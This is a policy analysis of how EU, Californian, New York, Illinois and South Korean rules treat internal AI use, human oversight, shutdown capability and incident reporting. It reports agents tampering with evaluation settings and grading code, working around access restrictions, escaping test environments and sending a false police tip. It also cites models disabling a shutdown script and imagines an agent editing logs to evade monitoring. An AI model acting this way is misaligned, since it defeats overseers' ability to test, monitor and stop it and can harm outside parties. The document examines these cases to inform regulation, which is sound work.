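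According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't rely on test results if the model can change the test.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California has since sued the company, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026), and the EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

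Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models acting on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. According to Fortune (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

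*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) reports that agents from Google and Meta have also escaped their test environments. Much of the public record of incidents comes from the companies themselves, and independent experts who advise the Commission have warned that many may go unreported.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed a dispute over whether the AI Act covers events like these. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the main statements. The Commission's position, which an official explained to Euronews anonymously, depends on three premises:

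1. The Act applies to a model once it is on the EU market.
2. A model that escapes from a test and affects the EU market should be treated as if it were on that market.
3. The Act's exemption for testing stops protecting the developer once the model is outside the test environment.

The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing itself. But Hugging Face operates globally, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

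Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. On this view, the legislators did not foresee the problem.

The Act's text mostly supports Scannell. Under Article 3, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense, and Hugging Face did not use them. The official's test, an impact on the EU market, resembles part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition concerns how dangerous a model is, not whether it is on the market.

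Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental break-in fits that definition poorly, so this exclusion would probably not help the Commission much.

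The comparison with a virus has a similar weakness, because biosafety rules apply inside the laboratory, whereas the AI Act was written largely as a law on products.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the break-in came days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties on developers of the most advanced models had already applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

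### The argument from everyday internal work

The argument for applying the Act is stronger when a company's own staff use a model for real work. Pistillo starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that builds its model into a coding assistant for its own engineers in Paris has arguably put that assistant into service. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for general-purpose models would then begin when the engineers start using the assistant, even if no customer ever uses it.

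One objection is that this relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but can't override it. Article 2 applies the Act to *systems* that a company puts into service, but to general-purpose *models* only when the company places them on the market. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital's next sentence weakens the objection for the invented developer, because it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

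Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model is used. If all the staff using it are in California, the company has not supplied a system for its own use in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if those staff send the system's output to colleagues in Europe.

The Act separately exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, since recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently. EU chemicals law draws a similar line based on the research's scale and purpose. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, but using a model to make the next product's training more efficient would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is the weaker test, because some pure science is done on a huge scale.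 Purpose can also be unclear, since a general discovery may end up in the next commercial model. But a model that the company always intended to sell could hardly have research as its sole purpose.

Pistillo's argument does little to help the Commission with the Hugging Face case, because Pistillo accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, is probably exempt. The argument could matter more for Anthropic, whose October report covers both evaluations and ordinary internal use.

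### The Code and models already on sale

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development. The Model Report must also cover any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

This wording doesn't settle the dispute, because a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law behind it. Pistillo distinguishes what a developer must do before releasing a covered model from whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. If the hypothetical developer sells its model in December, the AI Office can ask how it managed the risks in October. If it instead cancels the sale and keeps the model for its own researchers, no Model Report is due, and the Office would have to rely on an argument like Pistillo's.

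The Commission could also have grounds to regulate an unreleased version of a model already on sale. Its July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does after the start of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer tests a new version of a model that EU customers already use, and both versions come from one pretraining run, the guidelines would treat them as one model. It would then be unclear whether the exemption for testing before a model reaches the market applies. A new version from a separate run would be a different model, even if the company sold it under almost the same name.

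Euronews reported that the disputed incidents happened before the models were on the EU market, so this argument would work only if those models shared a pretraining run with a model already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an easier case because Anthropic had released it in 2025. But its false tip went to a police force in Philadelphia, and the Act's heavier duties would apply only if Haiku counted as a model with systemic risk.

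Even if the Act does not cover the July break-in, the AI Office can examine how OpenAI secures the models it sells in Europe.

### California's confidential summaries

California's law explicitly covers internal use. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Two of the ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover concern internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

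A large developer must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. According to the California Legislature's digest of the act, developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models.

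The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could send a page saying only that it had assessed the risk and found it low. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticises existing rules for this kind of omission and proposes disclosures that companies could use in both public documents and confidential reports. Internal models also have no customers who need a stable version, so developers may change them continuously, and a quarterly summary could describe a version that staff no longer use.

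The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high, so an internal model could break into another company and still fall far below it. Ordinary hacking law has no such threshold. Separately from the state's lawsuit, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the nonprofit's suit is completely without merit.

New York's RAISE Act will likewise require plans and risk reports for internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Those plans must also meet the Act's requirement for detail. In Illinois, outside auditors will be able to check each year whether a company followed its own rules for internal use, but not before 2028.

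### The invented developer's three months

The hypothetical developer's staff start using the model on 17 September 2026, and sales begin on 17 December. The table shows what applies between those dates, assuming the company has signed the EU Code.

| Rule | 6×10^25 operations | 2×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Safety and risk management, with no means of enforcement | The same |
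| EU AI Act | Disputed before release; the case is stronger if staff in the EU use the model | The same |
| EU Code | Risk assessment throughout; internal use described in the Model Report | The same |
| California | Nothing | Framework covering internal use; summaries to Cal OES |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing | Nothing until 2027 |
| South Korea | No safety duties | Lifecycle duties if the model meets the other tests, but the law may not reach a foreign company before it affects Korean users |

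Suppose in October an engineer gives the smaller model access to the company's network so that it can fix software overnight, and it breaks into a German supplier's database. California's law on frontier models wouldn't apply. The EU Code would require the company to reconsider whether it could keep using the model. On Pistillo's reading, the AI Act would cover the break-in if the company had put the system into service for staff in the EU, but Scannell might argue that the company was still developing the model. The supplier could sue or go to the police before anyone settles that question.

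With the larger model, Cal OES might receive its first summary only in mid-December, just as the internal period ended.

### Models too dangerous to sell

Regulators can use a model's release date as a fixed point for requesting documents, but some models may never be released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

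OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are, but Anthropic acknowledged the central problem with rules that depend on release. Under such rules, a company that keeps a more dangerous model for its own researchers may have fewer duties than a company that sells a fairly safe one and has to publish reports about it.

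### A limit on using models for AI research

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would directly regulate how companies use their own models to automate frontier AI research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it is not yet law. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. A very large developer could use only a certain share of its computing power for frontier AI research. It would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using that model to automate such research. During the wait, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves both the share and the length of the wait blank.

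Suppose the wait were 60 days and the invented developer were covered. Its researchers could start using the model for AI research on 16 November. If the company retrained the model on 1 November, the wait would start again and last until 31 December. Customers could then use the model for AI research from 17 December, two weeks before the company's own staff could.

Both versions of the model exceed the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, but the bill would cover the company only if it had also spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Training the smaller model took about 42 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $104 million, and the larger model would cost around $350 million. Experiments, staff and other training runs would have to account for the rest of the $1 billion.

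Becker argues that AI development is outpacing safeguards, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The waiting period is meant to interrupt a cycle in which each model quickly helps to build a stronger one, before people have had time to examine it. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and for wider agreements. They have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also list serious weaknesses:

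- Companies could do their research with efficient models trained below 10^25 operations, which are exempt.
- Startups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the results might find their way back to that developer.
- Each developer could choose how to measure its computing power, and independent verification would not begin until October 2028.

Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB* but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, because Cal OES could impose further limits on the pace of AI progress from July 2027, and few public bodies have experience setting such limits. An OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 and doubts that a cap on the *share* of computing power is the right measure, because a company could expand its research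 by buying more computers for customers at the same time.

Opponents could also argue that the bill would slow developers subject to California law while leaving others, such as those in China, free to continue. Supporters have no complete answer to this, since a state can't bind foreign competitors. They can reply that the law would apply to some of the world's leading developers, and that an international agreement might not be reached in time.

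A companion bill, AB 1, would require developers to assess severe risks before using a model internally and before releasing it. Congress could block parts of either bill. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

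## Keeping humans able to oversee and stop a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest legal counterpart to the OECD's clauses on human oversight and safe override, 1.2(b) and 1.4(b). It covers only high-risk systems, meaning AI that is used in an area the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, or built into certain regulated products. It will not apply before December 2027. Neither the AI Act nor California's law on frontier models expressly requires developers of powerful general-purpose models to be able to switch them off.

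### What Article 14 requires

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify safeguards for the customer to carry out, or do both. For example, a hiring tool might hold back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, or the provider might use the manual to instruct employers to have a second recruiter check a sample.

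The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
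- intervene, or halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure

The words "in a safe state" matter most for systems that act on the physical world. Abruptly stopping a program that controls a chemical plant's valves could be more dangerous than letting it run for another minute.

Article 14 requires that people be able to do these things. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, or specify how many outputs someone must check or how fast a stop must work. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

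The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must also inform workers before using such a system on them, and job applicants must be told that it is helping to decide about them.

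The deployer can still organise its own resources as it chooses, so a bank could assign one recruiter to oversee thousands of decisions. An official could argue that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support", but the article sets no ratio of overseers to decisions. The 2026 amendments did not change the staffing duty, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

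### Powerful models, high-risk systems and the postponement

A system is classed as high-risk based on what people use it for. A small program that ranks CVs is high-risk, while a general coding assistant built on the hypothetical developer's larger model normally isn't, even though it could do far more damage. If a bank adapts that assistant to rank job applicants, the bank can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in Article 14. The developer would have to supply documentation about the model but would not have to build a stop button for the bank's system.

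The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them less than a week before that date. Systems in the listed sensitive areas now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the earlier date covers employment, education and credit assessment. The EU's legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would supervise and assess these systems.

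A further clause could extend the delay for some products. The duties apply to systems already on the market when they begin only if the design later changes significantly. A company that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that design without meeting Article 14, and employers using it would not have to meet Article 26 either. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, in which case few vendors could rely on the clause for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

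The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a general right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Where exceptions allow such decisions, the person can usually demand that a human intervene. The AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI is also in force, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies must now take measures to help their staff develop knowledge of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

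### South Korea's duty and its exception

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that provide "high-impact AI" to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area. These areas include drinking water, medical devices, school assessment, and judgements about people such as employment and loan decisions. The Act has been in force since January 2026, so the duty formally took effect almost two years before its European counterpart.

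South Korea's requirement covers very little in practice. The science ministry's guidelines largely confine high-impact AI to systems that make decisions without human involvement, such as fully automated hiring. When the law took effect, the government said that no domestic service yet qualified, although highly autonomous vehicles might later, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The decree also exempts self-driving cars, nuclear facilities and digital medical products from some or all of these duties if they comply with the laws for their own sectors.

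A company therefore has an incentive to have a person make the final hiring decision, because doing so takes its hiring tool out of the category, and the Act's supervision duty then doesn't apply to that person's work. The company could avoid the duty by using an employee who approves every recommendation unread, unless the ministry looked at how the reviews worked in practice.

The EU and Korea also assign responsibility for oversight differently. In the EU, a company that uses a hiring tool must provide competent people to oversee it. The Korean ministry treats that company as a "user" whom the law protects, and places the duties on the tool's developer and reseller. The developer and reseller can design a review screen, but they can't give the employer's recruiters more time or the authority to reverse a rejection.

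### Loss of control in the EU Code and in California

For the most powerful models, the rules address human control mainly by asking developers to assess the risk of losing it. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must cover. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists possible causes, including deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-replication and models that create other models.

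An appendix to the Code of Practice lists factors that can create systemic risk, including a model's ability to evade human oversight, its access to tools and the level of human oversight. A company that signs the Code should therefore treat the same model as riskier when it runs unattended overnight than when an engineer approves each command. Under the fourth commitment in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the company must consider this when deciding whether to proceed with the model. But the Code does not specify who must be able to halt a running model, or how quickly.

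The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025) covers two forms of loss of control. A model may evade control, or it may carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Both count only above the law's high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage, whereas the EU Code's definition has no such minimum.

The second category includes the absence of oversight in its definition of the harm, but it doesn't require a developer to provide oversight. Suppose an agent steals from thousands of accounts while an employee clicks "approve" on each batch without reading it. Because the statute doesn't define "meaningful", the developer could argue that a human supervised the agent, and the state could reply that the supervision was not meaningful.

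Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that policymakers still lack a shared, actionable understanding of loss of control, even though the term appears in both California's law and the EU Code. Its *Loss of Control Playbook* proposes distinguishing degrees of loss of control. That would be useful because an agent that ignores one instruction to stop requires a very different response from a model that nobody can ever shut down.

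### The shutdown duty California did not adopt

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified copy under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

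The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The larger version of the hypothetical model would have met both thresholds, so the company would have needed a working shutdown procedure before training began. The duty would have applied only to models "controlled by a developer", which sensibly excluded weights that other people had downloaded.

Unlike a bare promise, SB 1047 would also have required the developer to re-evaluate its capabilities and safeguards every year and, from 2026, to have an outside auditor check its compliance. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. If a large developer promises in its framework that engineers can halt every copy within five minutes, it must keep that promise, but it is free to leave the promise out.

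### A stop button for a hiring tool and a coding agent

A stop mechanism is useful only if it works and someone has the time to decide, enough information to see the problem and the authority to use it. These conditions are quite different for a system that makes recommendations than for one that takes actions.

Suppose the bank receives 6,000 applications and its hiring tool recommends rejecting 4,800 of them. If one recruiter has an eight-hour day to review the rejections, each gets six seconds. At two minutes each, the review would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. The bank could give the recruiter every control that Article 14 calls for and still have no real oversight.

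Suppose a software company lets a coding agent built on the same model work overnight, and the agent runs 20 commands a minute. It misreads an instruction and begins deleting customer records. If the engineer on call needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert, the agent will have run another 200 commands. The engineer can't react fast enough to prevent this, so the company has to decide beforehand which actions the agent can't take without approval.

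| Condition | Hiring tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Rejections wait several days before applicants receive them | The agent pauses before deleting data, spending money or changing access rights |
| Information | The full application, the reasons for the score, and rejection rates for different groups | A log that the agent cannot alter, and a plain account of what each risky command would change |
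| Authority | The recruiter can reverse a decision or suspend the tool without a manager's consent | The engineer on call can halt the work even if a deadline slips |
| Working mechanism | Suspension holds all unsent rejections, and staff can restore rejected candidates | A control outside the agent's reach cancels its credentials and stops its processes, including any other agents it has started |

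Stopping the hiring tool prevents new mistakes but doesn't help people it has already rejected, so the power to reverse an output matters as much as the stop button. Stopping the coding agent suddenly can itself cause damage, for instance by leaving half of a database in a new format and half in the old one. The company can reduce that danger by having the agent work on a copy and keeping a backup that the agent can't access.

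The switch must also be outside the agent's working environment. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that a script was due to shut down. Some models disabled the script to finish the task, even when they were told not to interfere, and in one setup this happened in 97 per cent of runs. The task was artificial and the models are now old, so the figure can't be used to predict what a current agent would do at a bank. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on a stop command that the agent has to carry out itself. The agents that ran commands on OpenAI's research computers in July show that access controls can fail outside such experiments too.

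If the bank's hiring tool were on the EU market after December 2027, Article 14 would require most of what the left-hand column lists in some form. The article would not apply to the coding agent unless the company used it in a listed area or a regulated product.

### Whether human overseers catch mistakes

Research on automation bias is much older than today's models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computerised aid and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

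Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 per cent for those with moderate experience, and 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. The study was small, and a good system would make far fewer mistakes. But rarer mistakes could be even harder to catch, because radiologists who have seen a long run of correct suggestions have little reason to doubt the next one.

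A hiring study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), is closer to the bank's case. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI systems, some of which favoured a particular race. With no recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they followed the system's preference up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not making real hires. Professional recruiters might be more careful because their reputations are at stake, or less careful if they have only six seconds for each application.

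Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that they depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they usually can't do. He argues that these policies are worse than useless because they make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame for failures from the officials who bought the system to the employee who didn't notice the problem.

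Others make the same criticism of Article 14. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on oversight with "no evidence that it actually works". An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". The forum post goes too far, since even in the mammography study the most experienced readers overcame nearly half of the wrong suggestions. The evidence fits the weaker claim well that a human reviewer is an unreliable safeguard unless someone has shown otherwise.

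There is less evidence on agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving each step. This may be a sensible use of attention, or they may have grown used to the agent. We can't tell which from these figures, because they count interruptions and not the mistakes that users missed.

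### Oversight that someone has tested

The best reply to these findings is that oversight is a task, so people can improve its design and measure how well it works. In *To Trust or to Think?*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 participants. Those who had to do something before relying on the computer's advice, such as making their own decision first, followed wrong advice less often than those who just received the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a vendor that designs around its customers' preferences may remove the feature that works.

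Airports have long tested their baggage screeners by using software to insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags and counting how many the screeners notice. The bank could test its recruiter in the same way by adding 100 invented job applications that its tool had wrongly marked for rejection. If the recruiter caught 80, the true detection rate would probably be between about 70 and 90 per cent. If the recruiter caught only 25, the bank would know that the recruiter's review missed most wrongful rejections.

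That number changes what other checks are worth. Suppose 2 per cent of the 4,800 rejections are mistakes, which is 96 people, and the recruiter carefully reviews a random sample of 300. A recruiter who recognised every mistake would almost certainly find at least one. If the recruiter recognises only a quarter of them, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.25)^300 ≈ 0.78

The bank would then have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong. A software company can similarly test its ability to stop a system by adding harmful commands to the approval queue and timing how long staff take to cut off a running agent.

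The AI Act comes nearest to requiring such a test. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems before sale, against measures defined in advance, to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including the Article 14 requirement for human oversight. A strict regulator could reasonably conclude that a provider can't show that oversight is "effective" without testing it on people. But the Act doesn't mention seeded errors or a minimum detection rate, and a provider might test only that the stop button works. Deployers have no explicit duty to test their overseers, even though their staff and deadlines largely determine how well oversight works.

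South Korea's guidelines call for regular inspections and staff training, but the Act sets no standard for how many errors a supervisor must catch. The EU Code treats measuring a model's ability to evade oversight as one way to make evaluations more reliable, but it has no measure of whether human supervisors notice when it does. California requires either test only if the developer has promised it in its own framework.

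Green's proposal would go further than any of these laws. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review that evidence before the agency could go ahead. He wrote it for governments, but a company could apply the evidence requirement to its own products. The invented developer, for example, could refuse to let its coding agent run unattended until the engineer on call had stopped it in a drill.

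## Reporting incidents and admitting outside examiners

The OECD's traceability clause, 1.5(b), calls for records but doesn't require anyone to report incidents, so a developer could fully document a break-in by its own model and tell nobody. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing what went wrong, but no company has to use it. The EU and California require incidents to be reported to a specified recipient by a set deadline, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027.

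### What counts as an incident

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets the deadline in days. The state laws use the term "critical safety incident".

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
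| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same | The same |
| California | Theft of weights or tampering with them, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days | Cal OES | Yearly anonymised summary |
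| New York, from 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2029 |

The state definitions leave out some serious events. If thieves copied the weights of the invented developer's larger model and nobody was hurt, the company would normally have to tell the AI Office within five days. The three states' frontier laws would not require it to report the theft, because they treat stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

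Deception is the only incident category that requires no actual harm. Under the act on the Illinois General Assembly's site, this category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

In California and Illinois, a developer must disclose an incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

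### One break-in under four sets of rules

Suppose a delivery company with warehouses in all three states uses an agent built on the 2×10^26 model to manage stock. One night in January 2027 the agent breaks into a German supplier's network and steals passwords. It then edits its activity log so that the developer's monitoring software will not detect the intrusion. The developer's engineers discover this at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 20 January. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to 3 million euros.

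Under the EU Code, this incident is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by Monday 25 January. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Under the three states' laws, only the deception category could apply, because the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold and nobody was injured. Editing the log looks like a deceptive technique, but the company must decide whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Its lawyers could argue that the agent was only trying to get stock figures. An official could reply that a model able to hide its actions from its developer's monitoring could also hide something much worse. If the official is right, the company must report to New York and Illinois by 10 a.m. on Saturday 23 January, and to California by 4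 February.

Suppose the agent also started a conveyor belt, which broke a worker's arm. The incident would probably count in all three states as loss of control causing bodily injury, although the Illinois act does not define loss of control. A minor accident could therefore require a report even though a much more sophisticated attack would not.

Only the EU deadline would apply to the 6×10^25 model. Illinois encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require them to.

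The *ASSURE Act* (2026) page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face break-in, met California's threshold. The break-in happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the evaluation was designed to provoke deception of the company's monitors. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

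A short deadline gives officials time to warn others, but the first report may contain little. Illinois lets a developer amend its report later. California's 15-day deadline allows a fuller report, though by then another company may have suffered the same attack. The deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so none would have helped during the weeks before Anthropic noticed its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

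### What officials and the public learn

An incident report to California can be very short. The state's section on incidents, reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The EU Code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the root cause, the company's response and any related near misses. An investigator could start work from the EU report, but would need to ask the company for more information if given only the California one.

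California and Illinois also let members of the public report incidents. Illinois officials must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review one from the public. They can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Individual reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

The public instead gets yearly summaries. California's first report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and Illinois's two years later. Both states must combine and anonymise the information. This will be difficult with perhaps five companies working at the frontier, because a detailed description of one break-in might identify the developer. But a summary as vague as "two incidents involving loss of control" would give other companies almost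 no help in preventing similar incidents.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* listed areas California needs to strengthen, including whether enough information is reported on serious incidents. Publishing a precise account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat it, but officials could share technical details privately with other developers and still tell the public which company was involved.

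### Employees who report problems

Developers decide whether an event meets these definitions, so employees may be the only people able to reveal that a company misclassified one. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing AI risks when they report concerns to regulators or internally. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

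The Illinois act similarly bars a developer from retaliating against such an employee, or silencing the employee by contract, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give anyone who uses the internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. They must also show the complaints to directors and officers at least every quarter, except to any director or officer a complaint concerns.

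These whistleblower protections cover only risk staff, so an accountant who noticed that the company had concealed an incident would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The act sets no fine for retaliation and gives employees no right to sue under it. It also exempts staff reports from public disclosure if they were made under "Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Courts would probably read this as a drafting mistake.

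In New York, a general labour law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It bans retaliation against employees, contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff. An employer that dismisses or demotes a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. Since November 2025, anyone with a professional connection to a model developer has been able to send the AI Office an encrypted report through an online tool, in any official EU language. Reports can be anonymous, and the Office can reply through the tool.

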